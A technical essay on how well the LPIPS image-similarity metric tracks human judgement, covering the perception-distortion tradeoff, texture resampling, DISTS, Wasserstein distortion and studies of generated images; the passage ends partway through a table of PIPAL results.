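An experiment with handwritten digits shows the conflict between closeness to a reference and realism for two different distances. Blau and Michaeli tiled 100 small squares into one image, each holding a digit or a blank, and added noise. The estimate with the lowest squared error averages all the squares that could lie behind the noise, so it is blurry. The other estimate picks the single most probable square, so it involves no averaging. But one square in eleven was blank, while any particular digit image had a probability of 1 in 59,400. As the noise grew, the blank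 became the most probable answer more often, and the restored image filled up with blanks. Each blank was a valid square, but the set as a whole looked nothing like the originals.

The severity of the conflict depends on the distance used. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 super-resolution algorithms using six distances, including one that compares VGG features and is closely related to LPIPS. They measured realism with a no-reference metric instead of human raters. No algorithm combined very low distortion with very high realism on any of the six plots, but the conflict tended to be milder for distances that capture what an image shows.

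The conflict also applies only near the limit of what any algorithm can do. An algorithm far from that limit can be improved to produce images that are both more realistic and closer to the reference, so distance can correlate well with perceived quality. This probably helps to reconcile the theorem with the results on BAPPS, where much of the damage was crude and a version closer to the original would often look better too.

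### A worked example

Replace the image with a single number $X$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Noise with variance 1 is added, so the algorithm sees $Y = X + N$, and suppose it can only multiply $Y$ by a constant $a$. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-aY)^2\big]=(1-a)^2+a^2=1-2a+2a^2$$

and the output has variance $2a^2$. The last column below gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions that is 0 when they match.

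| $a$ | Squared error | Output variance | Divergence from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.153 |
| 0.6 | 0.520 | 0.72 | 0.030 |
| 0.707 | 0.586 | 1.00 | 0 |

The lowest error is 0.5, at $a=0.5$, but the outputs then have only half the variance of the originals and cluster too close to zero. In a photograph, missing variance in the fine detail appears as blur. Setting $a=0.707$ restores the variance to 1 and makes the outputs indistinguishable from real values, but raises the error by 17%. Because the curve is convex, the divergence falls fastest at first, and raising the error from 0.50 to 0.52 removes about 80% of it.

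With $a=0.5$, the best observer could tell a real value from an output only about 58% of the time. But an image contains many thousands of values, so a small shortfall in each can add up to an obvious difference.

For squared error, there is an exact formula for the best possible curve, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) credits to Freirich and others:

$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

$D^*$ is the lowest possible error, $P$ is the permitted gap from the true distribution, and $P^*$ is the gap at the lowest error. Both gaps are Wasserstein-2 distances, which for two normal distributions with the same mean equal the difference between their standard deviations. In the example, $P^*$ is $1-0.707=0.293$. The error at perfect realism is therefore $0.5+0.293^2=0.586$, as in the table.

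A different algorithm could randomly draw one of the originals that might have produced $Y$, in proportion to their probability given $Y$. Its outputs would be perfectly realistic too, but its squared error would be 1.0, twice the minimum. Blau and Michaeli prove that drawing this way always gives exactly twice the minimum squared error, so perfect realism never requires more than that. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by about 3 dB. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, describe the same factor of two for compression when the whole sequence of outputs must look real.

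The figure has some practical support. *Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) describes a decoder with a setting that trades PSNR for realism, tested on photographs of bedrooms. It measures realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the deep features of two whole sets of images without pairing them. FID improved as PSNR fell, then began to level off once PSNR had dropped by about 3 dB.

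### LPIPS as a squared error

These results carry over to LPIPS quite directly, because LPIPS is itself a squared error, between features instead of pixels. Man, Ohayon and colleagues (2025), in *Proxies for Distortion and Consistency with Applications for Real-World Image Restoration*, give a short proof. With the weights as in the LPIPS code, multiply each unit-length response by $\sqrt{w_{lc}/N_l}$ and string all the results into one long vector $z$. The LPIPS distance is then

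$$d(x,x_0)=\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2$$

For any squared error, the average splits into two parts, provided the algorithm knows nothing about the original beyond its input:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Z-\hat Z\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert Z-Z^*\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat Z-Z^*\rVert^2$$

$Z$ and $\hat Z$ are the features of the original and the estimate, and $Z^*$ is the average of the features of all the originals that could have produced the input. The first part is the same for every algorithm, so ranking algorithms by average LPIPS is the same as ranking them by how close their features are to $Z^*$. Because $Z^*$ is an average, it need not match the features of any image.

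Man and colleagues used this to rank face-restoration models without the originals, by training a network to approximate the average. If the network gave the exact average, the estimated and true scores would differ by a constant. On one of their test sets, the gap for squared error was nearly constant, between 69 and 75 across eight models. The gap for LPIPS varied proportionally more, from 0.07 to 0.12, so the estimate of the average features was rougher.

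The factor of two also applies to LPIPS. An algorithm that sampled a plausible original at random would be perfectly realistic, but its average LPIPS would be twice $\mathbb{E}\lVert Z-Z^*\rVert^2$. In principle, a less realistic algorithm could have an average LPIPS as low as half that.

Man and colleagues' results on real damaged face photographs partly support this view. On one of three collections, ranking the six models by estimated LPIPS almost exactly reversed their ranking by FID. DiffBIR, a diffusion model, had the best FID (40.9) and the worst estimated LPIPS (0.283), while CodeFormer had the worst FID (52.8) and the best estimated LPIPS (0.205). DiffBIR also had the best FID and the worst LPIPS on a second collection, but it was worst on both measures on the third. FID is only a proxy for human judgement, so these results are suggestive at best.

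The reference is usually a real photograph, so an image whose LPIPS distance from it is near zero, as it can be with light compression, should look real too. Restoration models rarely get that close. Man and colleagues tested eight models on images of faces that they had damaged artificially, so that the originals were available, and the models scored between 0.31 and 0.47. At such distances, many different images can have the same score, and some look natural while others don't.

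Researchers still disagree about what LPIPS measures, as two papers from 2026 show. *Flow Map Denoisers* groups it with squared error as a measure of distortion. *Residual Diffusion Implicit Models* plots it against PSNR as the perception axis, on the grounds that it favours realistic texture even when the detail is invented. Such a plot is informative, because LPIPS tolerates some changes that PSNR doesn't. But both metrics measure distance from the same reference, so the plot shows a tradeoff between two kinds of closeness to that reference, not between closeness and realism.

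### When people prefer the test image

If LPIPS measures closeness to a reference, it should fail when a test image is better than its reference. In *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that tests this, DiffIQA. They cut 29,868 crops of 512 × 512 pixels from existing collections, internet photographs and their own pictures. They then used a diffusion model to make six altered versions of each crop, choosing settings at random and sometimes slightly damaging the crop first, so that some versions came out worse than the original and others better.

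A group of 240 people saw each version beside its original, in random order, and said whether one looked worse than, similar to or better than the other. At least three people judged each pair, which gave 537,624 judgements. Chen and colleagues dropped the pairs with a three-way split, which left about 177,000 images. Raters judged 42.5% of the generated images better than the reference and 42.7% worse.

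The table shows the percentage of the time that each metric agreed with the raters. The last row is LPIPS after Chen and colleagues retrained it on a mix of datasets that included part of DiffIQA.

| Metric | Reference better | Test image better | All DiffIQA test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 92.1 | 18.2 | 45.6 |
| SSIM | 93.0 | 20.1 | 47.1 |
| LPIPS | 94.7 | 23.7 | 50.0 |
| LPIPS, retrained | 91.6 | 35.4 | 55.6 |

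LPIPS agreed with raters in 94.7% of pairs where the reference was better, but in only 23.7% of pairs where the test image was better, which is worse than guessing. It still did slightly better than PSNR and SSIM, which have the same weakness.

If every comparison had been between a reference and an altered version of it, LPIPS would have scored exactly 100% and 0%, because the reference's distance from itself is zero. The actual scores are less extreme, so at least some comparisons were presumably between two altered versions of the same photograph.

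The overall score of 50.0% depends on how often the test image was better than the reference. That was the case in about 63% of the comparisons, calculated from the averages. With an even split, LPIPS would have scored 59.2%. LPIPS would look excellent on a benchmark with hardly any improved images, and most older benchmarks are like that because their makers start with good photographs and damage them.

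Retraining LPIPS raised its score on improved images only from 23.7% to 35.4% and slightly lowered its average on three standard datasets, from 75.4% to 73.6%. This suggests that the problem is less the weights than the form of LPIPS, which is lowest when an image matches the reference, whatever the weights are. Chen and colleagues' own metric, A-FINE, adds a separate term for naturalness.

DiffIQA measures perceived quality, not realism, but Chen and colleagues told raters to pay particular attention to deformed or fake details and to mark an image as worse if such details harmed its fidelity. So the raters did not simply prefer sharp images full of obvious errors.

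### When there is no reference

Images generated from text have no original to compare with, because a prompt such as "a dog on a beach" has countless correct answers. Researchers instead use LPIPS to measure the distances between several images generated from one prompt, to see how varied they are.

Some papers use LPIPS to measure variety among generated images, where a high score is good. *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of how text-to-image systems depict cultural artefacts, treats a high LPIPS between images generated from different random seeds as a sign of high diversity. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports 1 − LPIPS as a similarity score, where smaller values mean more variation, and uses other models trained on human preferences to judge quality. Measuring quality separately makes sense, because a model that produced the same flawless photograph every time would score zero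 for variety, while one that produced a different unrealistic image every time could score very high.

Another option is to measure LPIPS between generated images and unrelated real ones. Abdulkadir (2026) did this in *Synthetic Leprosy Image Generation Using Mask-Conditioned Latent Diffusion and Transfer Learning*, which adapts a model trained on photographs of chronic wounds to produce pictures of leprosy wounds. Each of 136 real wounds was compared with five randomly chosen partners:

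| Pairs compared | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|
| Real and real | 0.667 |
| Real and generated, before adaptation | 0.806 |
| Real and generated, after adaptation | 0.765 |
| Generated and generated, after adaptation | 0.734 |

Two real photographs of different wounds have an LPIPS distance of 0.667, so a score such as 0.765 can't be interpreted without that baseline. Abdulkadir makes the same point and also reports the kernel inception distance, which compares whole sets of images and fell from 0.167 to 0.089 after adaptation.

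Even with the baseline, the improvement is hard to interpret as greater realism. The adapted model sometimes generated paper forms, screens and flat grey rectangles. It had learned the rectangles from training photographs in which software had painted over colour-calibration cards. Some real test photographs also contained such rectangles, and Abdulkadir notes that part of the closer match may come from copying them. A generated image can therefore match real ones more closely by reproducing a flaw in the data.

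### Is fidelity what LPIPS measures?

People who use LPIPS can accept all this and still defend it, because realism isn't always the goal. Blau and Michaeli give medical imaging as a use where accuracy may matter more. A restored scan that looks natural but shows a tumour the patient doesn't have is worse than a blurry one. If LPIPS measures closeness to the original, it might be the right score for such work.

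That defence needs LPIPS to register changes in content, and the evidence from super-resolution that it does so is poor. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, studied hallucination, meaning content that a model lost, altered or invented. They shrank 90 photographs from 512 × 512 to 128 × 128 pixels and had six generative models enlarge them again. Two hundred people compared the 540 results with the originals and rated hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), with about 20 ratings per image. The raters were told to ignore differences in sharpness or noise alone.

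The table gives the correlation between each score and the average rating. Pearson's correlation, unlike SRCC, measures how well a straight line fits the relationship.

| Score | SRCC | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| DISTS | 0.066 | 0.069 |
| LPIPS | 0.083 | 0.089 |
| PSNR | 0.162 | 0.181 |
| A-FINE | 0.173 | 0.299 |
| Distance between CLIP features | 0.282 | 0.273 |
| Vision-language model asked for a rating | 0.497 | 0.482 |
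| VHA | 0.618 | 0.645 |
| VHA+ | 0.659 | 0.675 |

The SRCC for LPIPS was 0.083, which chance alone could plausibly produce with 540 images. PSNR did slightly better, as did a distance between features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. But no ordinary metric came close to the methods designed to detect hallucination.

VHA, Ryou and colleagues' own method, uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The model lists things visible in the original, such as objects, text, colours and textures, and writes a short question and answer about each. The method then compares the probability the model assigns to each answer when given the original and when given the enlarged version. If the original shows a sign and its letters are wrong in the enlarged version, the probability of the correct answer falls. The same procedure starting from the enlarged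 image detects things the enlargement added. VHA+ is a smaller network trained to predict the VHA score directly.

Questions about the scene, objects and text alone gave an SRCC of 0.539 with the human ratings, while questions about colour, edges and texture alone gave 0.204. LPIPS was more closely related to the answers about colour, edges and texture, which is consistent with its training on BAPPS. It can penalise a wrong letter much less than a change in grain across a wall.

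Blurry images show the same mismatch in the opposite direction. Ryou and colleagues also scored bicubic enlargement, which interpolates between pixels and adds no new detail. On their main set of photographs, it had a much worse LPIPS (0.456) than any of the six generative models (0.286 to 0.383), but by the VHA score it hallucinated less than all of them. A doctor reading a scan might well prefer the blurry image that LPIPS ranks last, although people didn't rate the bicubic images in this study.

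This is one benchmark, from a team promoting a rival metric, and parts of its design put LPIPS at a disadvantage. Raters ignored sharpness and noise, which are real differences from the original that LPIPS is supposed to register. All the results came from generative models doing the same fourfold enlargement, so they probably varied less in fidelity than a mixed collection would. The correlations also pool 90 photographs, and LPIPS scores vary a lot between scenes even for the same method. Comparing the six versions of each photograph only with each other would remove that variation and might give LPIPS a higher correlation.

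## The case that LPIPS fails on textures because it compares position by position

LPIPS often ranks textures differently from people, even when people judge closeness to a reference, as the BAPPS raters did. So the mismatch can't come from asking people a different question from the one the BAPPS raters answered.

A texture, such as grass, gravel, foliage, fabric or fur, is a surface of repeated elements that vary somewhat in position, size, colour and orientation. Two photographs of neighbouring patches of a lawn look nearly the same, even though their blades of grass are in different positions. Swapping one sample of a texture for another is called texture resampling. People barely notice it, but a metric that compares images position by position registers a difference wherever the blades don't line up.

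This matters for generated images because models routinely resample textures. A small or heavily compressed photograph of a lawn doesn't record where each blade of grass was, so a model that restores it can produce convincing grass but can only put the blades in the right places by luck.

Calibration did little to prepare LPIPS for resampled textures, because the calibration data contained few examples of them, if any. Every test patch in BAPPS, the dataset used for calibration, is an altered copy of its original, so most elements stay in or near their original places.

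### A lawn with two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels, one responding to bright blades of grass and the other to the dark gaps between them. Along a row of the reference image, the responses alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Shifting the grass by one step swaps the two responses at every position, though the texture looks the same to a person. With both channel weights set to 1, the squared differences add up to 1 + 1 = 2 at every position. This is the largest possible value, because responses in these networks are never negative and LPIPS scales them to length one.

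Now blur the reference until blades and gaps merge, so that both channels respond weakly everywhere, with (0.2, 0.2). Scaling turns this into (0.707, 0.707), and its distance from either (1, 0) or (0, 1) is

$$0.293^2 + 0.707^2 = 0.586$$

So LPIPS puts the blurred patch more than three times closer to the reference than the shifted one.

A one-step shift is the worst case because it puts a gap where every blade was. In a fresh sample, where blades and gaps fall at random, half the positions match by chance and the average distance is 1, still well above the blurred patch's. The factor of two from the previous section also appears here. The average of the two possible responses, (0.5, 0.5), has a squared distance of 0.5 from each, and a random sample scores twice that. The blurred patch gets close to 0.5 but can't reach it, because its scaled responses must have length one.

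Averaging each channel over the whole row separates the images correctly. The reference, the shifted copy and the fresh sample all average 0.5 in both channels, while the blurred patch averages 0.2.

The toy example exaggerates the problem. A real network has hundreds of channels, and blurred grass activates different ones from sharp grass. Its later layers also cover larger areas, so they respond similarly to any patch of the same lawn. LPIPS doesn't always favour blur either. In the study by Ryou and colleagues, it gave bicubic enlargement a poor score. In practice, the severity of the problem depends on how much damage a copy can suffer before LPIPS ranks it behind a fresh sample.

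### Textures judged by people

Comparing images position by position seems to hurt LPIPS quite a lot on textures. Ding and colleagues, who introduced DISTS in 2020, compared a photograph of grass with a JPEG-compressed copy and a fresh sample of the same grass. People rated the fresh sample higher, but LPIPS and seven other metrics, including PSNR and SSIM, scored the compressed copy as better.

One photograph proves little, so Ding and colleagues built a texture quality database, TQD. It has 10 textures, and each comes with 15 test images:

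- seven damaged copies, with noise, blur, compression or faulty colour
- four imitations made by different texture-synthesis programs
- four fresh crops from the same photograph

Ten people ranked each set of 15 by similarity to the reference. Ding and colleagues merged the ten rankings into one, computed its correlation with each metric for each texture, and averaged the correlations across textures. They also used SynTEX, an older database by another group, which has 105 imitations of 21 textures from five synthesis programs. The table gives each metric's SRCC with human judgements.

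| Metric | TQD | SynTEX |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.307 | 0.620 |
| LPIPS | 0.392 | 0.663 |
| PieAPP | 0.718 | 0.715 |
| IGSTQA | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| DISTS | 0.910 | 0.923 |

IGSTQA is a metric for textures, and PieAPP is a general metric that comes with the dataset of the same name.

LPIPS does only slightly better than SSIM on both databases, and much worse on TQD than on SynTEX, probably because the two sets contain different kinds of images. Every image in SynTEX is an imitation whose elements are out of place, so misplacement adds a similar amount to all the distances, and the remaining differences can still produce a fair ranking. TQD mixes images that kept their layout with images that didn't, and a metric that compares positions will tend to rank the first group too high.

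The size of DISTS's lead on TQD calls for caution, because Ding and colleagues built both the metric and the database. They also trained DISTS to give small distances to pairs of crops from one texture, which is close to what TQD tests. TQD is small too, with ten textures and ten raters. SynTEX is better evidence because other researchers made it, and DISTS leads LPIPS there by 0.26. PieAPP's score also complicates the case. PieAPP has no special treatment of textures and was among the metrics that ranked the JPEG grass above the fresh sample, yet it did far better than LPIPS on TQD as a whole.

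LPIPS distances are usually smaller between two samples of the same texture than between samples of different textures, such as gravel and cloth. Ding and colleagues cut nine patches from each of 112 photographs in the Brodatz collection, a standard set of textures, and used a simple program to identify each patch's texture from the nearest labelled patches. With LPIPS as the distance, the program was right 96.0% of the time in colour and 86.1% in greyscale, compared with 39.7% and 21.0% for SSIM and 99.5% and 96.8% for DISTS. LPIPS has trouble with a finer comparison, between a fresh sample and a spoiled copy of the same texture.

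### How DISTS compares textures

DISTS is based on the observation that channel averages separate the images in the toy example. Ding and colleagues first checked whether averages hold enough information about real textures. They recorded 1,475 averages for a texture photograph, one for each of the 1,472 VGG channels that LPIPS also uses and three for the colours of the image itself. They then adjusted the pixels of a random image until its averages matched. The result looked similar to the original texture, although there are far fewer averages than pixels. Its quality fell between that of textures made with an older model using 710 statistics and a model using about 306,000.

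The check follows a 1962 proposal by the vision scientist Béla Julesz that a set of local statistics determines how a texture looks. If two images share those statistics, people should see the same texture.

For each channel, DISTS computes two terms that have the same form as the two factors of SSIM:

$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\qquad s=\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

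Here $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_{xy}$ are the means, variances and covariance of the channel's responses to the two images, taken over the whole image and not over small windows. The texture term $l$ compares only the averages. The structure term $s$ is high when the channel responds strongly in the same places in both images. The distance is

$$D = 1-\sum_{i}\left(\alpha_i\, l_i+\beta_i\, s_i\right)$$

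where $i$ runs over all 1,475 channels and the weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are positive and sum to 1.

The structure term $s$ alone would not solve the problem, because in the toy lawn it scores the blurred patch above the shifted copy. The shifted copy is bright exactly where the reference is dark, so their covariance is −0.25. Each has a variance of 0.25, so $s$ is −1, the lowest possible value. The blurred patch has no variance, which gives $s=0$.

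| | Shifted copy | Fresh sample | Blurred patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS distance | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Texture term | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Structure term | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| DISTS distance, equal weights | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DISTS distance, 80% on texture | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

With equal weights, DISTS ranks the fresh sample ahead of the blur, but it ranks the shifted copy ahead only if the structure terms have less than about 24% of the total weight. Ding and colleagues likewise report that the texture weights must add up to more than the structure weights for DISTS to tolerate resampling reasonably well.

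They trained the weights in DISTS to match human scores for 10,125 damaged versions of 81 photographs, from a database called KADID-10k. At the same time, they trained them to minimise the distance between two patches from the same texture photograph, using 5,640 photographs of textures. The network's filters stayed fixed, as in LPIPS.

### What repairs the texture scores

DISTS differs from LPIPS in several ways. To test how much each difference contributes, Ding and colleagues trained intermediate versions on KADID-10k and measured their SRCC with human judgements on both texture databases and on TID2013, the collection of ordinary damaged photographs.

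| Version | TQD | SynTEX | TID2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, retrained | 0.401 | 0.589 | 0.824 |
| Position by position, with texture pairs in training | 0.685 | 0.782 | 0.776 |
| SSIM-like terms in small windows | 0.667 | 0.744 | 0.828 |
| SSIM-like terms over the whole image | 0.795 | 0.877 | 0.835 |
| Whole image, with texture pairs in training (DISTS) | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.830 |

Every version except the first also has smoother downsampling and includes the input image as an extra layer. Those changes alone made almost no difference.

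Retraining LPIPS on human scores raised its SRCC on TID2013 from 0.670 to 0.824 but left its score on TQD, a texture dataset, at about 0.40. Training on more human judgements of ordinary image distortions therefore doesn't enable a position-by-position distance to handle textures.

Comparing position by position only partly explains why LPIPS fails on textures. Adding pairs from the same texture to the training raised the SRCC of a position-by-position distance from 0.409 to 0.685 on TQD, presumably by moving weight to channels that respond evenly across a texture. However, it lowered the SRCC on TID2013 from 0.825 to 0.776. Comparing statistics over the whole image helped more on textures without lowering the SRCC on TID2013, and the two changes together worked best.

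So the third view of LPIPS is broadly right. Much of the metric's weakness on textures comes from comparing images position by position, and some of the rest comes from its training data.

### Real crops against synthetic ones

A 2026 test gives less favourable results for all these metrics. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026), in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, propose a model that describes a texture with 512 learned statistics and generates new samples of it. To choose a metric for judging the samples, they tested the metrics themselves. Two crops from one photograph of a texture should look more alike than a real crop and a synthetic one, so a metric that matches human perception should give the real pair the smaller distance.

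They used nine high-resolution photographs, including grass, pebbles, cloth, marble and glitter. From each, they took 10,000 pairs of real crops. They also paired 10,000 real crops with samples from each of three synthesis methods, two of their own and an older one. The metrics were LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim, a learned distance that other researchers published in 2023. In the table, "nearest synthetic" is the smallest average distance among the three methods.

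| Metric | Grass, two real crops | Grass, nearest synthetic | Pebbles, two real crops | Pebbles, nearest synthetic | Textures where the real pair was closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.288 | 0.272 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0 of 9 |
| DISTS | 0.273 | 0.271 | 0.245 | 0.268 | 4 of 9 |
| DreamSim | 0.198 | 0.268 | 0.176 | 0.224 | 7 of 9 |

With four average distances to compare for each texture, the real pair would have the smallest by chance in about two of the nine textures. LPIPS never gave the real pair the smallest distance, and on grass, stars, rubber and glitter it gave it the largest.

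The toy example suggests a reason. Zhao and Simoncelli made the synthetic samples from statistics averaged over 10,000 crops, so each sample has typical amounts of everything, whereas a real crop can have an odd clump of grass or one large pebble. On average, a typical image is closer to a random real crop than another random crop is, just as the blurred patch was closer to the reference than a fresh sample was. This would favor the synthetic samples under any distance measure, but LPIPS apparently isn't sensitive enough to their flaws to offset the effect.

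The differences in average LPIPS distance are also small. For grass, the averages for the four kinds of pair lie between 0.272 and 0.288, while individual distances vary by about 0.02 from pair to pair. The score for any one pair of images would therefore be of very little help in telling whether one of them was synthetic.

Zhao and Simoncelli used no human raters in this test. They assumed that people see two real crops as more alike than a real crop and a synthetic one, which is plausible for flawed imitations but less certain for good ones. DreamSim rated some synthetic flower and glitter samples as closer than the real pairs, and that may not be a mistake. The modest score for DISTS is more telling because Simoncelli helped develop it. On TQD, DISTS ranked damaged copies below fresh crops, but it is much less reliable at telling a real texture from a decent imitation.

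LPIPS can also go badly wrong on textures when an image is optimised for a particular LPIPS value. *Texture Interpolation as Texton Matching* (2026) is about generating a texture halfway between two others. One of its controls optimised an image directly for LPIPS. The image was degenerate, yet it reached an almost perfect halfway score of 0.50. Its measured realism was lower than that of the paper's proposed method, but not lower than that of every other method.

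### When position does matter

Averages make a metric tolerant of resampling, but they discard position, which matters in many images. Signs reading STOP and POTS have the same averages in channels that respond to single letters or strokes. The same problem arises with a face whose eyes are in the wrong place, or a tiled floor whose pattern doesn't line up with the wall.

DISTS guards against this with its structure terms, but it balances texture and structure the same way in every image and every part of an image. Most photographs contain both. In a picture of a farmhouse beside a heap of hay, the straws could sit anywhere but the windows could not. In the 2021 paper that followed DISTS, Ding and colleagues trained super-resolution models to minimise different metrics. The model trained to minimise DISTS gave sharper images than most but distorted structured regions and added noise to textures.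 On another set of super-resolved images, DISTS agreed with raters less often than LPIPS did (70.4% against 76.8%).

Their repair, A-DISTS, estimates how likely each part of an image is to be texture. In a window of 21 × 21 positions, it divides the variance of a channel's responses by their mean and averages the result over the layer's channels. Textures are fairly even, so they give low values, while an isolated edge gives a high one. Ding and colleagues fitted a formula that turns this value into a probability $p$, using 5,000 patches that they had labelled by hand as texture or structure. The similarity for each window is then

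$$p\,l+(1-p)\,s$$

so texture terms dominate in the hay and structure terms in the farmhouse. A-DISTS takes the lower of the two probabilities for the reference and the test image. If compression has left visible blocks on a smooth meadow, the meadow no longer counts as texture and the blocks raise the distance.

The estimate of whether an area is texture or structure depends on scale. In the farm photograph, single straws count as structure in the earliest layer. In the middle layers, the window covers enough straws to form a repeating pattern, so the area counts as texture. In the last layers, the window also includes the edge of the heap and the farmhouse, so the area counts as structure again.

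A-DISTS does worse than DISTS on pure textures because it works locally. Its SRCC on SynTEX is 0.760, compared with 0.923 for DISTS and 0.663 for LPIPS. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that it matters little for natural photographs, which mostly mix objects and textures.

### Regions of adjustable size

Wasserstein distortion handles the conflict with a single setting, the width of the region over which it compares statistics. *Wasserstein Distortion* (Qiu, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) bases the measure on a model of human sight. At the centre of gaze, the visual system registers fine detail and its exact position. Towards the edge of the visual field, it pools information over larger and larger areas, so people notice gravel but not where each stone lies.

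For every position in the image, the method collects the responses in a region around it, with nearby positions counting for more. It does this for both images and measures the distance between the two collections. Qiu and colleagues use a simplified version that needs only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\nu$ of each channel $c$ in the region:

$$\sum_{c}\left(\mu_{c}-\mu^{0}_{c}\right)^2+\left(\nu_{c}-\nu^{0}_{c}\right)^2$$

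The superscript 0 marks the second image, and the final score averages this quantity over positions.

With a width of zero, each region holds a single position, so the standard deviations vanish and the sum becomes the squared difference between responses, a position-by-position comparison like the one in LPIPS. With a very large width, every region covers the whole image and only overall statistics count. Qiu and Wagner (2024), in *Low-Rate, Low-Distortion Compression with Wasserstein Distortion*, prove that the measure approaches these two extremes smoothly. For textures, at the large-width extreme, it equals the distance between the distributions that the two images come from, which is one way to measure realism.

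If the responses in the toy lawn aren't scaled to length one, the shifted copy has a distance of 2 at a width of zero, and the blurred patch has one of 0.68. If the region covers three positions with equal weight, the shifted copy's distance drops to 0.22, because its means are 1/3 and 2/3 where the reference has 2/3 and 1/3, and its standard deviations are the same. Over five positions it drops to 0.08. The blurred patch stays at 0.68 throughout, because its responses don't vary and the reference's do.

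Equal weights, however, can give a distance of zero between different responses. If a pattern repeats the responses a, b, c, any three neighbours include one of each, so a region of three equally weighted positions has the same contents in the pattern and in a copy shifted by one step. Qiu and colleagues therefore use weights that shrink steadily with distance from the centre. They prove that with suitable weights of this kind and a finite width, only identical responses give a distance of zero.

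To show the effect of the width, they started from random pixels and adjusted them to lower the distortion from a photograph of pebbles. A width near zero reproduced the original photograph, while a very large width produced a new bed of pebbles. At a width of about 40, each pebble still had a recognisable counterpart in the original but differed in size, shape, orientation and markings.

The width can also differ from place to place. Qiu and colleagues set it to zero in the parts of a photograph that people tend to look at and increased it with distance from them. Where the remaining areas were mostly texture, the reproductions were plausible substitutes for the originals. Others were plausible only to someone looking at the main subject. In one, the foul lines on a playing field were in the wrong place. Qiu and colleagues attributed this to the VGG network, which is known to reproduce long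 straight lines poorly. Shrinking the photograph before processing helped by making the network's filters cover more of the scene.

### Texture in compressed photographs

The evidence so far comes mostly from images that contain nothing but texture. Ballé, Versari and colleagues (2024), in *Good, Cheap, and Fast*, tested Wasserstein distortion on whole photographs. They took C3, a compression program that fits a small network to each image, and changed the score it tries to minimise. Raters saw part of an original photograph beside two compressed versions, which they could switch between with a key, and picked the one that looked more like the original. The study covered 41 photographs and 29 combinations of method and file size.

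The versions fitted to Wasserstein distortion clearly beat the version fitted to LPIPS. The comparison slightly favours Wasserstein distortion, because fitting to LPIPS alone was unstable and Ballé and colleagues had to mix LPIPS equally with mean squared error.

Wasserstein distortion predicted the ratings with a Pearson correlation of over 0.94, better than LPIPS, DISTS and a multi-scale SSIM. Each rating is an average over many photographs for one method at a given file size, which is easier to predict than the ranking of single images. Ballé also helped to invent Wasserstein distortion.

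Still, the raters were judging similarity to the original, as in BAPPS, and they favoured a method that rearranges textures. In one photograph, the lines on a roof no longer matched the original, but the roof looked better than the flat surface that mean squared error produced. For grass, the decoder also needed random noise. Without it, the decoder had to build irregular grass out of regular lines, which looked wrong.

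Some researchers who compress images to very small files now treat LPIPS as old-fashioned. *Generative Latent Coding for Ultra-Low Bitrate Image Compression* (2025) lists it with PSNR and multi-scale SSIM among the "pixel-level distortion metrics". The paper shows two compressed images, of which the better-looking one scores worse on all three metrics but better on DISTS. Its main results rely on DISTS and on comparisons of whole sets of images. The researchers judged for themselves which image looks better, and they did so for a single example. LPIPS doesn't compare pixels, but like pixel metrics it compares each position in one image with the same position in the other, and a very small file can store little about where things are.

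Text, unlike texture, benefits from a stricter comparison of positions. Ballé and colleagues compared a constant region width with widths based on a prediction of where people look. The predicted widths are narrower at likely points of gaze, so the comparison there is closer to position by position. These widths made text substantially clearer, and raters preferred the results at larger file sizes.

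## Does the agreement hold for images made by generative models?

Super-resolution is the best test of LPIPS on generated images, because the original photograph is available for comparison and the models still have to invent detail. Shrinking a photograph to a quarter of its width and height leaves one pixel in sixteen. Regression models, which are trained to keep the average error small, produce blurry images. GANs and diffusion models add sharp detail, such as leaves, hairs and bricks, that can look right without matching the photograph.

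Several research groups have collected human ratings of images made by generative models and compared them with LPIPS. They asked people which of two images was closer to the original, which looked better, or how good a single image looked. None asked whether an image was a real photograph, so the results concern similarity and perceived quality, not realism.

### The first drop, on GAN outputs

Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020) introduced PIPAL, the first image-quality dataset to include GAN outputs. They cut 250 patches of 288 × 288 pixels from high-quality photographs, favouring textures that are hard to restore, and made 116 altered versions of each. Some versions had ordinary damage such as blur, noise or compression. Others came from denoising and super-resolution programs, including 19 based on GANs. Raters made 1.13 million choices between versions of the same patch, judging similarity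 to the original.

To turn the choices into scores, Gu and colleagues used the Elo system from chess. Every image starts with 1,400 points, and the expected probability that a rater prefers image A to image B is

$$P_{A>B}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R$ is an image's current score. After each choice, the winner gains 16 points times the probability that it would have lost, and the loser drops by the same amount. An upset therefore moves the scores more than an expected result does.

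The table gives the rank correlation (SRCC) between each metric and the human scores.

| Type of image | LPIPS, AlexNet | LPIPS, VGG | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage | 0.594 | 0.409 | 0.359 |
| Denoising | 0.669 | 0.720 | 0.454 |
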